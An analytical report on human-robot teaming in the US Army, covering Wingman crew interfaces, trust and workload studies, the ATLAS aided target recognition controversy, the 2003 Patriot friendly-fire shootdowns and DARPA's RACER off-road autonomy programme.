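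Operators also found it hard to place waypoints on a touchscreen map in a moving vehicle, and a stylus worked worse than a finger. The robot's waypoints appeared slightly out of place because the software's estimate of the vehicle's position was not accurate enough. One commander's screen did not reliably register touches at about 13°C, a mild temperature for a combat vehicle.

Some of these difficulties had not shown up in the simulator. The gunner there used a gamepad because the real weapon handle was not available, so he learned on controls with different buttons and sensitivity. The simulator's software could also swing the gun automatically towards a target found by the long-range sight. The crews liked this feature and asked for it on the real robot, but faulty elevation data made it too inaccurate to use there, so they had to aim by hand for long periods.

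When the link to the robot failed, the display showed only that communications were down, with no instructions for restoring them. Crews also wanted the map to show the link's range, which was roughly 1 km. The Army's driving software already supported rules for what a robot should do after losing its link, but Wingman was not using them.

Despite this, the soldiers and marines reported no information overload. They wanted more information, and the robot's driver often felt he had too little to do. These workload results are encouraging, but two people operated one robot, and they never had to drive it with live rounds loaded.

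### Showing what the machine is doing, and why

More information on a screen doesn't necessarily help an operator. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory proposed the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, a way to choose what to display, with three levels. The first is what the machine is doing now, including its goal and plan. The second is its reasons, including the constraints it has considered. The third is what it expects to happen next and how uncertain that is.

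Suppose a robot scout turns off its planned route. A first-level display would show the new route. A second-level display would add that the robot had found the bridge blocked, and a third-level display would add that the detour should take six minutes and may break the radio link for two of them. A crew with that forecast can wait calmly through the break or order the robot to stop before the link drops. Wingman's link-loss message gave only first-level information. The engineers planned to add an instruction to wait while the system reconnected, but the message still would not explain why the link had failed.

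Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested the three levels of transparency in an experiment published in 2016. Participants directed a mixed group of simulated uncrewed vehicles, and for each mission a software assistant recommended a preferred plan and a backup. Every participant completed eight missions at each level. In three of the eight, the preferred plan was wrong because the assistant lacked information that the participant had, such as the commander's intent.

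People got better at accepting the assistant's sound plans and rejecting its bad ones as the display explained more. They didn't take longer or report a higher workload, and they trusted the assistant more. The results favor transparency, but the participants were choosing between two prepared plans at a desk. A gunner with a target visible for 50 seconds has much less time to read an explanation.

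Explanations also do little to restore trust after a robot makes a mistake. The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* describes an experiment in which participants watched several soldier-robot teams. The robot always explained its actions, its reasons for them and the outcome it expected, and in some trials it added its underlying logic. The soldier always responded correctly to events, while the robot occasionally misread them. Participants' trust depended on the robot's reliability, however much it explained, and they continued to rate it lower after seeing an error.

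The two experiments are compatible because they measured different things. Mercado's participants used the explanations to catch bad plans, whereas the Army's participants only watched and gave ratings. An explanation can help operators reject a machine's error without making them like or trust the machine, and for a combat crew, catching the error matters more.

The laboratory has since worked on tools for reviewing a robot's behaviour after a mission as well as during it. Mobility Engineering Technology's *How the US Army is Advancing Research in Robotics, AI and Autonomy* describes tools meant to let soldiers see when and why an autonomous system has deviated from its plan. Soldiers could then correct its behaviour by guiding its machine learning. This could be very useful, but a robot that has learned from one crew may behave differently from the one the next crew trained on.

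### Trust that matches the machine

Trust is calibrated when people rely on a machine about as much as its reliability in the current conditions justifies. For example, a robot might need help once every 20 km on a dirt track but once every kilometre in scrub. An operator who checks it equally often in both places is either wasting attention on the track or relying on it too much in the scrub. The operator therefore needs to know where the robot is weak, which an average reliability figure would not show.

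The Wingman crews said they felt unsafe because the weapon was unreliable. It had misfired in several runs, so their distrust was reasonable. Schaefer and colleagues treat the crews' loss of trust as a problem, since people who distrust a robot may stop using it even when it works. But training the crews to trust that gun more would have been a mistake, at least until the engineers fixed it.

The reverse problem, over-reliance, tends to grow during long periods without failures, when checking the machine seems pointless. Two of the eight Wingman participants asked for more varied training, partly because practising a single scenario too often can make a crew overconfident. The crews also wanted to practise failures such as a lost link. Such practice would show operators the machine's limits.

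The U.S. Army has sometimes made larger claims about trust than its studies support. Its *Research suggests soldiers ai are trusting one another* describes a simulated Wingman gunnery study with West Point cadets. The researchers said they wanted to assess possible ways of measuring trust and cohesion in future teams. Such a study is weak evidence that soldiers trust a robot, and weaker evidence that they trust it the right amount.

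### Mode confusion and slow takeovers

An operator may trust a machine appropriately and still misunderstand what it is currently set to do, a problem called mode confusion. Wingman's jumping gun is an example. Crews routinely disarmed the weapon between engagements, and even between targets in one engagement, which the developers had not expected. If the gunner disarmed it and then pressed the palm switch on the handle, the system entered a "surveillance mode" that raised the gun but left the camera where it was. When the weapon was armed again, both moved and the video jumped.

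The gun was working as designed, but the gunner experienced the behavior as a fault. Crews triggered it by following a safe habit. The engineers disabled surveillance mode on the vehicle. Before two of the live engagements, the gunner found he had no control of the weapon, and after one emergency stop the crew had trouble regaining control.

*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) includes a rule that would help in such cases, which is that a system should indicate whether the human or the machine is expected to act at a particular time. It also requires automation to step in once a user is ignoring a critical amount of information. These two rules can conflict, because an operator who is already missing information may well miss the notice that the software has taken over a task.

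Taking control back is slow for a different reason. A person who has been driving the robot already knows its speed, its surroundings and what it just did, but one who has only been monitoring it must notice the problem, find the robot on the map, understand the video and decide what to do before touching the controls. If this takes five seconds, a robot moving at 40 km/h travels about 56 m, and the radio delay adds to that distance.

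Monitoring also leaves people with little to do, so they look elsewhere or take on other jobs. Wingman crews suggested giving the underused robot driver more tasks. But combining jobs can hurt performance, as an older simulation study by Joyner (2006) found. Participants acted as a vehicle gunner looking for nearby targets while they monitored, managed or remotely drove a ground robot. They found fewer targets than when they had only the gunner's job, and did worst when they had to drive the robot. The simulated equipment is now 20 years old, but a modern operator still has to divide attention between two places.

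Good displays can shorten the takeover by keeping the robot's recent movements, current mode and next action in view. A robot can also signal for help earlier, or slow down when its confidence drops. Stopping gives the operator time to work out what has happened, but a robot that stops under fire may be destroyed first.

### How researchers measure workload

The simplest way to measure workload is to ask people about it. On the NASA Task Load Index, a common questionnaire, they rate mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and how well they think they performed. Ratings are easy to collect and capture strain that an observer may miss. But people adapt to a heavy load by dropping tasks, so someone who has stopped reading radio messages may honestly report feeling fine.

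Researchers can measure performance, such as missed targets or the delay before a report, and physical signs such as heart rate. The Army's Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory in New Jersey combines performance data, soldiers' own feedback and physiological measurements, according to Barth (2026). Each type of data can show what the others miss. For example, good performance with a racing heart suggests that a crew is near its limit, and missed targets with little sign of strain suggest that it has stopped paying attention.

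The Army also predicts workload before it builds equipment, using a computer model called IMPRINT that estimates demand from the tasks people must do. *A Procedure for Collecting Mental Workload Data During an Experiment* (Mitchell, Abounader and colleagues, 2009) describes how to collect ratings that analysts can compare with those predictions. The predictions depend on which tasks the model includes. Wingman's designers, for example, did not expect gunners to disarm the weapon between targets, and a model built on that assumption would have left the task out.

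### Thirteen soldiers in simulation, September 2026

The most recent test of a larger team is an Army Research Laboratory study dated 30 September 2026, which Military Times summarises. For two weeks, 13 soldiers operated a simulated formation with a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles and an aircraft from the Army's Future Vertical Lift programme. They also shared "launched effects", small drones that a vehicle or aircraft releases during a mission. People controlled the opposing force, so it could respond to the soldiers' actions.

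The researchers found that the soldiers adapted quickly, developed effective ways of coordinating and reported stable workload as missions became more complex. They concluded that this kind of air-ground teaming was feasible under the conditions they tested. Military Times does not name the workload scale or give scores, and it reports no figures for missed targets, late reports or lost robots.

With so few participants, a modest increase in workload could easily go undetected even if average ratings stay stable. Suppose 13 soldiers rated their workload out of 100 at the start and end, the average change was zero, and individual changes had a standard deviation of 15 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average change would run from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 9.

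An average can also hide one overloaded person. Even if none of the 13 soldiers had been overloaded, the true overload rate among similar soldiers could be as high as 21%, by the same kind of calculation. If the rate were 20% and overload struck each person independently, about three in four six-person crews would have at least one overloaded member. In practice, overload would not be independent, because crew members share the same mission and can help or hinder one another. The 13 soldiers appear to have worked as one formation, so the study may provide only a single case, observed for two weeks, of how well such a formation coordinates.

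The missions also became harder as the soldiers gained experience, so practice may have offset the extra effort that the harder missions required. That would be more reassuring for a unit that trains together for months than for one that receives replacements in the middle of a campaign. A second group that stayed on easy missions for the full two weeks could have helped to separate the effects of practice and complexity.

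Wingman is another reason for caution because its simulator provided automatic aiming, which failed on the real vehicle, and did not reproduce the shaking of the touchscreen. The 2026 simulation included contested conditions, but the summary does not state whether the soldiers also had to handle the kind of radio nets and reporting that made the 2024 platoon need a third control vehicle.

The study is therefore reasonable evidence that trained soldiers can run this formation in simulation without feeling overwhelmed, and a good reason to try it in the field, but it does not show that ordinary crews could manage it in combat. A companion study by the laboratory on autonomous reconnaissance and screening, where a force watches for the enemy ahead of the main body, listed trust between soldiers and robots, communications, shared understanding and mental load as needing more research.

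### Orders in ordinary language

One way to reduce the work at a crew station is to let soldiers tell robots what to do instead of using menus. By January 2021, an expert panel led by an Army Research Laboratory scientist had made 31 recommendations for spoken exchanges between soldiers and robots (Thropp, 2021). In August 2026, the laboratory showed technology for directing teams of air and ground robots with ordinary-language commands. According to ExecutiveGov, the software interprets the operator's intent, and the team shares a map that updates in real time and identifies what is in it. The announcement did not include test results.

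Such commands could remove much of what the Wingman crews disliked. A commander could say that the vehicle by the barn is friendly instead of opening several menus, and a driver in a bouncing vehicle would not need to touch an exact point on a map.

A touch on the map gives definite coordinates, even if they are wrong. With a spoken order such as "Cover the road behind the barn", the software has to interpret whether "behind" is relative to the speaker or the robot, and whether "cover" means to watch the road or to be ready to fire along it. A soldier in the same vehicle would probably know from the briefing. The robot may not have that information, and its mistake might look sensible until it reached the wrong side of the barn.

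Armies already restrict ordinary language where misunderstanding could kill someone. The Wingman crews had lessons in standard fire commands, with separate forms for starting an engagement, continuing to fire at the same target and moving to a different target. A casual phrase such as "now the other one" would blur these distinctions.

The software can reduce the risk by drawing its interpretation of an order on the map and waiting for the commander to approve it. For a route, this might take a second or two. But if every order needs a check, the commander has to study a screen again and saves less effort. A sensible compromise would let the robot act at once on orders that are easy to reverse, such as stopping or turning a camera, and require confirmation before it enters a new area or prepares a weapon.

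The laboratory wants these tools to work where communications fail, so the robot's first interpretation of an order matters more. A robot with a working link can ask which barn the commander meant, but one that has lost contact has to act on its best guess or wait, and the crew may not learn which barn it chose until the link returns.

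## Target recognition and the human decision to fire

Aided target recognition is software that searches a sensor's view for possible targets and shows them to a person, who confirms or rejects them. The red boxes on the Wingman gunner's video were a simple form of it. The US Army's best-known attempt to bring it into crewed armoured vehicles is ATLAS, which started around the end of 2018 and aimed to help tank crews find and engage targets faster. A soldier still fires the gun, but the software shapes most of what that soldier sees before firing.

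### From detection to shot

In an Abrams tank, the commander searches for targets and can turn the turret towards one. The gunner then centres the sight on it, chooses a gun and ammunition, measures the distance and fires. C4ISRNET's *How the Army plans to revolutionize tanks with artificial intelligence* (2020) describes how ATLAS automated much of this work, and Breaking Defense's *ATLAS* (2019) reports what the system's engineers said about where the crew would step in. The table draws on both.

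| Step | What the software may do | What the person can check |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Scan continuously and pick out possible targets | The same video, other sights and the view from the hatch |
| Label | List each object, perhaps with a description | Whether the picture fits the label; the crew can add or delete objects |
| Prioritise | Rank the threats (a planned upgrade in 2020) | Whether another object matters more |
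| Aim | Turn the gun to the chosen object and suggest ammunition | The object through the gunsight, and the suggested settings |
| Approve | Nothing | Whether the object is hostile and who is near it |
| Fire | Nothing until a soldier presses the switch | Whether the gun is still on the right object |
| Abort | Nothing | Any reason to stop before the shot |

The list shows only what the software has found, so a soldier working through it will not come across a camouflaged vehicle that the software missed. ATLAS's engineers therefore said crews would still train mainly to search for themselves, and could put their heads out of the hatches to look and listen. Someone operating a robot from a distance cannot check the robot's surroundings this way.

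Even when software labels a target correctly, firing may not be justified. Donald Reago, who directed the Army's night-vision laboratory, gave the example of software detecting a human who appears to be carrying a weapon. That person might be an enemy, an allied soldier or a police officer, and Reago said the soldier using the software had to decide whether the person was hostile.

The gunner has the best chance to catch an error after the gun has turned, because the gunsight is the most detailed sensor available. But by then the software has picked out the object, aimed the gun at it and suggested the ammunition, so a hurried gunner has little left to do except fire.

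The soldier has to press a palm switch to fire. Bob Stephan, the ATLAS project officer, said that the firing pin could not reach the weapon unless the soldier did so. Inspectors can check a physical barrier like this more easily than a rule in software, although engineers could in principle build a device to press the switch.

The chance to abort ends when the shell leaves the barrel. On a remotely operated robot, the radio delay makes it end slightly earlier.

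### The 2019 alarm

The Army advertised ATLAS to companies in February 2019 as the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System. The notice called for vehicles that could find, identify and engage targets at least three times as fast as crews working by hand. Quartz published the details under a headline about AI-powered "killing machines". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who supports a ban on autonomous weapons, told Quartz that the US would drop its limits on them "as soon as it's politically convenient". Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped write those limits, thought ATLAS was more like the blind-spot monitor in a car. A person would still decide whether to fire, and might have more time to decide.

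Defense One's *US Military Changing ‘Killing Machine’ Robo-tank Program After Controversy* (2019) reported that the defence secretary's office had quickly suggested changes to the notice. The Army then added a paragraph stating that ATLAS remained subject to the existing directive on autonomy in weapons and that the notice did not change policy, according to Quartz's *When is a killer robot tank not a killer robot tank?*. The paragraph clarified the Army's intentions but did not specify which functions the software would perform. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, welcomed the change but told Defense One that even under the directive it was unclear what counted as an autonomous weapon. By October 2020 the "Automated" in the project's name had become "Aided".

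The engineers' account of the palm switch was more informative than the new paragraph, but a remark by Bruce Jette, then the Army's head of acquisition, complicated it. "I flip it on. It hunts for targets and then goes and kills them," he said of an armed turret that appears to have been part of ATLAS, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He found it easier to build the whole sequence and insert "breakpoints" than to join separate functions together. If the turret worked that way, human approval was a stop added to a machine that could otherwise complete the sequence by itself. The Army could keep that stop indefinitely, but Russell worried that somebody could later remove it. The Army did not respond to the Bulletin's request for comment.

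### What the demonstrations showed

On 28 October 2020 the Army showed ATLAS to reporters at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. An infrared sensor on an experimental vehicle scanned a gunnery range, while the operator sat in a separate M113 for safety. Breaking Defense (2020) describes a touchscreen that showed close-ups of possible targets. The targets included dummies representing infantry and vehicles, and a real pick-up truck. When the reporter tapped one, the gun turned to it and the system chose suitable ammunition. The operator could then accept the settings, change them or disengage.

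The demonstration showed that the parts worked together, but it gave little evidence of how well crews would use them. The Army had disabled firing for the reporters, and the 44 soldiers who had tried the system since August had not fired live rounds either. C4ISRNET reported that most of the soldiers' trials used a virtual-reality copy of the controls. Officials declined to say how much faster ATLAS was than an ordinary crew. The often-repeated claim that it lets a crew engage three targets in the time it takes to engage one comes from Army publicity, including a video by Thompson (2020). The figure matches the goal in the 2019 notice, so it would be good to see measurements that support it.

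Involving soldiers this early was sensible. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that military software is more likely to contribute to accidents when operators can comment only at the final testing stage, after the basic design has become too hard to change.

The Army also hoped that ATLAS would let one person do the jobs of both commander and gunner. This would reduce the crew but remove a second person's judgment about the target. In an Abrams, the gunner looks at the target the commander has chosen and can disagree. If the jobs were combined, the person who taps an object on the list would also confirm it, with only the software's output as a check.

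ATLAS was later tested in more realistic settings. Photo captions on a defence blog, The Dead District (2021), describe the test vehicle firing live rounds during a 2021 Army exercise. In November 2022, soldiers tried ATLAS on an Abrams during mock battles in California, according to The War Zone's *M1 Abrams Tank Tested With Artificial Intelligence Targeting System* (2023). The Army's caption in DVIDS's *Project Convergence 2022* (2023) lists target acquisition, tracking and reporting among the functions the soldiers tested. None of these accounts gives the share of targets found, the number of false alarms or how often soldiers rejected a suggestion. The project's present status is unclear.

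### Target recognition in vehicles, 2025 and 2026

Newer Army projects do much of the same work. In December 2023 the Army asked companies for software to detect and recognise targets from armoured vehicles. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army wants target recognition and detection algorithms with machine learning* (2023) gives the aim as shortening the time from detection to attack. By April 2025 the XM30 programme was using the same project name for a system that spots drones. Army Recognition's *US Army Integrates AI Powered Onboard Anti-Drone System into XM30* (2025) bases this on an announcement by Duality AI, which won the contract.

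A drone detector can tolerate more false alarms than a system that aims at vehicles and people. A crew that shoots at a bird wastes ammunition and gives away its position, although stray rounds can still hurt somebody. The Army centre that built ATLAS's fire control is also working on defence against drones. Its software for a vehicle's remotely operated gun produced "promising results" in tests in April 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Armaments Center develops new counter-UAS capability*. The Army is still interested in ground targets, and *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025) describes how its sensor specialists have been adding target recognition to small drones that search for them.

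In November 2025, soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division spent a week training software to recognise wrecked vehicles on a firing range, so that it could label one as a tank, as the division's commander explained in Breaking Defense's *‘That’s a tank’* (2025). The software identified one target during the exercise, and the division hoped it would eventually distinguish between several. This is a reasonable first step, but recognising a wreck on a familiar range is much easier than recognising an unfamiliar tank behind a hedge or telling it from a combine harvester.

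In December 2025, BAE Systems announced plans to try its target-recognition software on the Bradley and the AMPV, a tracked support vehicle, at Army exercises starting the following month. Breaking Defense's *BAE to debut AI-powered target recognition on Bradley, AMPVs* (2025) reports that earlier military software had learned mostly from overhead images, so the company trained its model on simulated ground-level scenes. A BAE executive said that soldiers using the software always outperformed soldiers without it. He gave no error rates, and the Army had not bought the system.

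Aided target recognition was later part of a larger division exercise in 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale*. The published descriptions of these projects explain what the software is for but not how often it is wrong.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

In a hypothetical example, a vehicle's sensors scan 1,000 objects, of which 10 are real targets. The software finds 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 5% of the other objects.

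| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Other objects | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

The software classifies 95% of the objects correctly, but only 9.5 of its 59 alerts, or 16%, are for real targets. Other objects outnumber targets 99 to 1, so a 5% error rate among them produces about five times as many false alerts as correct ones.

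If an operator takes ten seconds to check each alert, checking all 59 takes almost ten minutes, more than eight of them spent on false alerts. A crew under fire doesn't have that long. The operator may start dismissing alerts at a glance because most have been wrong, and so dismiss a real tank, or may stop checking and approve whatever looks plausible.

Even a careful operator will approve some false alerts. If the operator rejects 90% of the false alerts and accepts 95% of the correct ones, they approve about nine real targets and five other objects, so more than a third of the approvals are wrong. If time pressure cuts the rejection rate to 70%, the wrong approvals rise to about 15 and outnumber the correct ones.

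The absence of an alert is much more informative, because only about one in 1,900 unflagged objects is a target. Crews may be tempted to stop searching, but that figure assumes that the software keeps finding 95% of targets. A new vehicle or new camouflage could make missed targets much more common. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information* (2024) notes that current classifiers perform poorly in complex settings that their training data did not represent.

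Designers can set the software to raise an alert only on stronger evidence. If 1 in 100 objects were a target, and the software found 95% of the targets while wrongly flagging only 0.5% of the other objects, about two-thirds of its alerts would be correct. In practice, the software usually misses more targets at a stricter setting. A crew expecting an ambush in open country would probably want a different setting from a crew driving through a town.

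The share of alerts that are correct depends on the surroundings as much as on the software. On a range with ten targets and ten other objects, the original system would raise an average of 9.5 correct alerts and 0.5 false ones, so 95% of its alerts would be correct. A demonstration on a range can therefore make the software look far more trustworthy than it would be on a busy road.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

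During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Official inquiries examined how the crews acted on a computer's wrong classification, so these shootdowns are better documented than any case involving a ground robot, although Patriot is much older than ATLAS and serves a different purpose.

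The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, when its flight path met the computer's criteria as it began its descent. The criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, although the Patriot crew faced a threat only from those Iraq might have.

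The Patriot crew saw a symbol on their radar display for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply. Its transponder had probably lost power without warning the airmen. The Patriot battery could also have checked a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. Part of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio relay through another battery and had poor information about the surrounding airspace.

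The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. *Lessons Learned*, published on the Australian Army website The Cove, gives a figure of three minutes, but this covers the whole period from classification to the aircraft's destruction. The Ministry of Defence found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. If the target had been a real missile, the same delay could have killed the Patriot crew. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

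Much less is public about the F/A-18 that a Patriot shot down on 2 April. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that two batteries mistook it for an incoming Iraqi missile and that soldiers violated standard launch procedures. The public summary of the investigation does not explain why the batteries made the mistake. The two cases point to different weaknesses, because the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado killed two people while following the rules, whereas human departures from the rules had some part in the second shootdown.

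The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It judged the missile defence a substantial success because crews had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was protecting. But it also found that the operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned to trust the software. This way of operating would suit a heavy missile attack, but in this war coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged.

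Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of about one in 20,000, far lower than the 5% in the illustrative example. But 2 of the 11 targets, counting the nine missiles and the two aircraft, were friendly. The Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley, a psychologist who led the Army's later effort to make Patriot operators more vigilant, blames a complex mix of human and machine failures. A third incident illustrates this mix. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter, whose pilot then bombed the radar. According to the Board, the attackers believed the battery belonged to the enemy.

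Patriot is only a partial guide to ATLAS. The soldiers who fired on the Tornado saw only a symbol on a radar display, while an ATLAS gunner can look at the object itself and so has a much better chance to disagree with the software. But the Patriot crew had an electronic way to check whether an aircraft was friendly. A civilian car has no transponder, so an ATLAS gunner has to judge it mostly by appearance and behaviour.

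### Does approval preserve judgement?

Defenders of systems like ATLAS argue that the approval step keeps the important decision with the soldier. Dawne Deaver, an ATLAS project leader, told C4ISRNET that soldiers could always override the system and decide for themselves whether a target was a threat. Defenders also point out that a tired gunner working unaided may overlook a tank or mistake a friendly vehicle for an enemy one, and that such a system could prevent both errors. Scharre argued that fractions of a second matter when two tanks can see each other, and that automating the slow manual steps leaves people more time for the decision.

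Critics expect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Russell thinks people who are fully engaged in a decision look for targets themselves instead of waiting for the machine to offer them. He asked how well the software would do in the car park of a truck stop, where different vehicles and people move close together. Scharre, who shares part of this concern, told Breaking Defense that bright red crosshairs around an object could lead soldiers to shoot when they shouldn't, and that yellow markings and strict accountability would encourage caution.

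Experiments give some support to both sides. *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* (Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson, 2017) reports that earlier studies had shown that highlighting targets can help people detect them. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information* cites research in which imperfect aids increased people's false alarms, narrowed their attention and left them less aware of their surroundings. In the planning experiment by Mercado and colleagues, fuller explanations helped people reject bad plans, which suggests that automation bias depends partly on design, at least in a desk task.

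The time left for checking each target depends on how crews use the time that the software saves. Suppose an unaided engagement takes 12 seconds, including four spent studying the target through the gunsight. If a crew with the software engages three targets in those 12 seconds, it has four seconds per target to select, aim, check and fire, so the check has to be shorter. If the crew engages two, it has six seconds per target and could keep the four-second check. The Army's "three targets in the time of one" describes a crew that uses the saved time to engage more targets, which weakens Scharre's argument that the software leaves people more time to decide.

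A trial could largely settle the dispute by including deliberate mistakes. Testers would have the software flag some friendly and civilian vehicles as possible targets, without telling crews when, and show the same vehicles unflagged to other crews. If crews with the aid shot at these vehicles more often than the other crews did, they would be following the label over their own judgement. The testers would need to repeat this under different amounts of time pressure and with realistic numbers of harmless objects. They should also count missed enemies, because a crew could avoid wrongful shots by never firing. If crews using the software made fewer mistakes of both kinds than crews without it, even when hurried, its defenders would have a strong case.

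The operator should also be as busy as a real one. Chen and Terrence came close to this in an Army Research Laboratory experiment that simulated a crewed vehicle. Participants worked as both gunner and robot operator, and received imperfect cues about targets. A new version could add the deliberate mistakes and a live tactical radio.

The number of deliberate mistakes in the test matters too. If crews wrongly approved none of 60, the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as about 5%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 deliberate mistakes with no wrong approvals. The test would need several crews, because crews differ and a single crew would soon learn to expect the mistakes.

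Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper, argues for certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, because the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. Before the award, testers could use a simulator and a prototype display to measure how often gunners wrongly approve targets. If approval turned out to be a formality, designers could still change the colours, the order of the list or how long the gunner must look through the sight before the switch works.

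## DARPA's RACER: vehicles that drive themselves off road

Target-recognition software can search only the ground that a robot's sensors reach, so the robot has to be driven within range. In the Army's early experiments, a soldier usually drove the robot by remote control. In 2021 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's riskier research, began a programme called Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency (RACER) to develop software to do the driving.

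Teams from Carnegie Mellon University, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the University of Washington each wrote their own software for the same model of buggy. DARPA's *RACER Revs Up for Checkered Flag Goal of High-Speed, Off-Road Autonomy* (2022) gives the goal as driving off road at least as fast as a person would, up to the vehicle's mechanical limits. The programme's manager, Stuart Young, used the Abrams tank as a benchmark. In AFCEA's *DARPA Envisions Commercial Uses for Autonomous Off-Road Vehicles*, he estimates that a tank averages about 28 km/h and goes much faster on trails.

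### From sensors to steering

Each buggy carried ordinary and infrared cameras, radar, inertial sensors that measure acceleration and rotation, and several lidars, which measure distance with laser pulses. Together these sensors produced four terabytes of data an hour.

Before the software can place an object on a map, it must determine where the vehicle is and how it is moving. *RoadRunner* (2024) describes X-Racer, driving software for the same Polaris buggy that DARPA used. X-Racer combines lidar and inertial measurements to track the vehicle's position without GPS or a precise map made in advance. A neural network then labels parts of the camera images with classes such as trail, ground, vegetation, rock and sky.

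The labels help the software distinguish between things with similar shapes. Tall grass and a boulder may have similar outlines in the lidar data, but the buggy can drive through the grass. A label alone is not enough, since the grass may hide a boulder. The software therefore uses both shape and labels to estimate how difficult or risky each patch of ground would be to cross, which engineers call traversability.

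Ditches are especially hard to detect. Suppose a sensor two metres above flat ground faces a ditch one metre wide. From 30 m away, only the top 7 cm of the far wall is visible, because the near edge hides the rest of the ditch. From 10 m, about 20 cm of the wall is visible. The full height of a half-metre rock would be visible from either distance.

Software learns much of this from examples, and off-road examples are scarce. DARPA gave the teams over 100 terabytes of recordings from more than 500 km of terrain, but Young told AFCEA that there would never be enough data because natural ground varies so much. The teams therefore also used self-supervised learning, in which a robot helps produce its own training examples. For instance, if it drives over brush and its inertial sensors register only a gentle bump, it can label its earlier picture of that brush as passable. This method is poorly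 suited to hazards such as cliffs, because driving over them could destroy the robot. The teams also used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from people's driving what kinds of ground they prefer to avoid.

The software then plans a path. In one common method, a form of model predictive control, it simulates many sequences of commands over the next few seconds. It scores each for time, roughness and the risk of collision or rollover, carries out the first part of the best one, and then plans again with new sensor data.

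Software that plans well can still fail if its map is wrong. *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026) describes a trial in which software drove a full-size Polaris military buggy over rough ground at 18 km/h, with a safety driver inside. The researchers gave the software the terrain and obstacles in advance, and the only sensor was a satellite and inertial unit that measured the vehicle's position to within a few centimetres. The trial therefore tested control of a vehicle on known ground, but not whether the vehicle could detect an obstacle such as a ditch by itself.

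The safe speed depends on how far ahead the sensors can detect hazards. If the software takes half a second to react and the brakes can slow the vehicle by 4 m/s each second on loose ground, the vehicle needs about 29 m to stop from 48 km/h. At roughly that distance, only a 7 cm strip of the ditch's far wall is visible.

Finally, the software has to revise its plan when the ground differs from what it predicted. On a steep or sandy climb the wheels slip, so the vehicle moves more slowly than its wheel speed suggests. In *Model Predictive Control for Aggressive Driving Over Uneven Terrain* (2023), a planner that ignored slip predicted that its chosen speed would make the vehicle leave the ground at the crest. Such a planner might apply too little power to finish the climb. Software can reduce this error by comparing predicted and measured motion and adjusting its model of the vehicle.

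False alarms are a problem too, because they slow the vehicle unnecessarily. The same paper gives 1 to 3 m/s as a typical safe speed for crossing a ditch, compared with normal speeds of 7 to 10 m/s in its tests. A vehicle that slows from 8 m/s to 2 m/s for a ditch that isn't there takes five seconds to cover 10 m instead of just over one.

### How uncertainty should change the speed

If a crest hides everything beyond 10 m, the vehicle in the braking example must keep to about 26 km/h or less to be able to stop within that distance. Before it can go faster, its software has to predict what lies behind the crest. DARPA's *RACER’s finish line* (2026) compares this to driving on a country road that dips over a hill. The driver keeps going at the top because roads rarely end there, but would slow down after noticing traffic cones and an awkwardly parked car. DARPA says RACER's software makes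 similar predictions and adjusts when the situation is ambiguous.

The comparison understates the risk off road, because roads are built to continue past a crest, and in open country there may be a drop behind it. If the software predicts the ground correctly behind 99% of crests and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake on a route with 50 crests is about 39%. That may be acceptable if a mistake means a hard bump, but not if it means a rollover. The software should therefore slow the vehicle more when a mistake could do more damage, even if the probability of a mistake is the same.

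Slowing down also gives the sensors more time. If the vehicle has slowed to walking pace and the ground ahead is still unclear, it can look from another angle or back away. If neither works, it should stop and, if the radio link is up, send its operator a picture.

None of this helps if the software is confident but wrong. Young said that RACER had no category for barbed-wire fences. A thin wire might barely register in the sensor data, and the software could label the field behind it as open ground.

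Separate monitoring software can catch some failures. DARPA (2020) describes earlier research in which such tools detected that noise or an obstruction had spoiled an aircraft's camera feed, and stopped the aircraft until it could safely resume. HRL Laboratories showed its own tools on a Polaris military vehicle. But a monitor that checks picture quality would probably miss the fence, because the picture could be clear.

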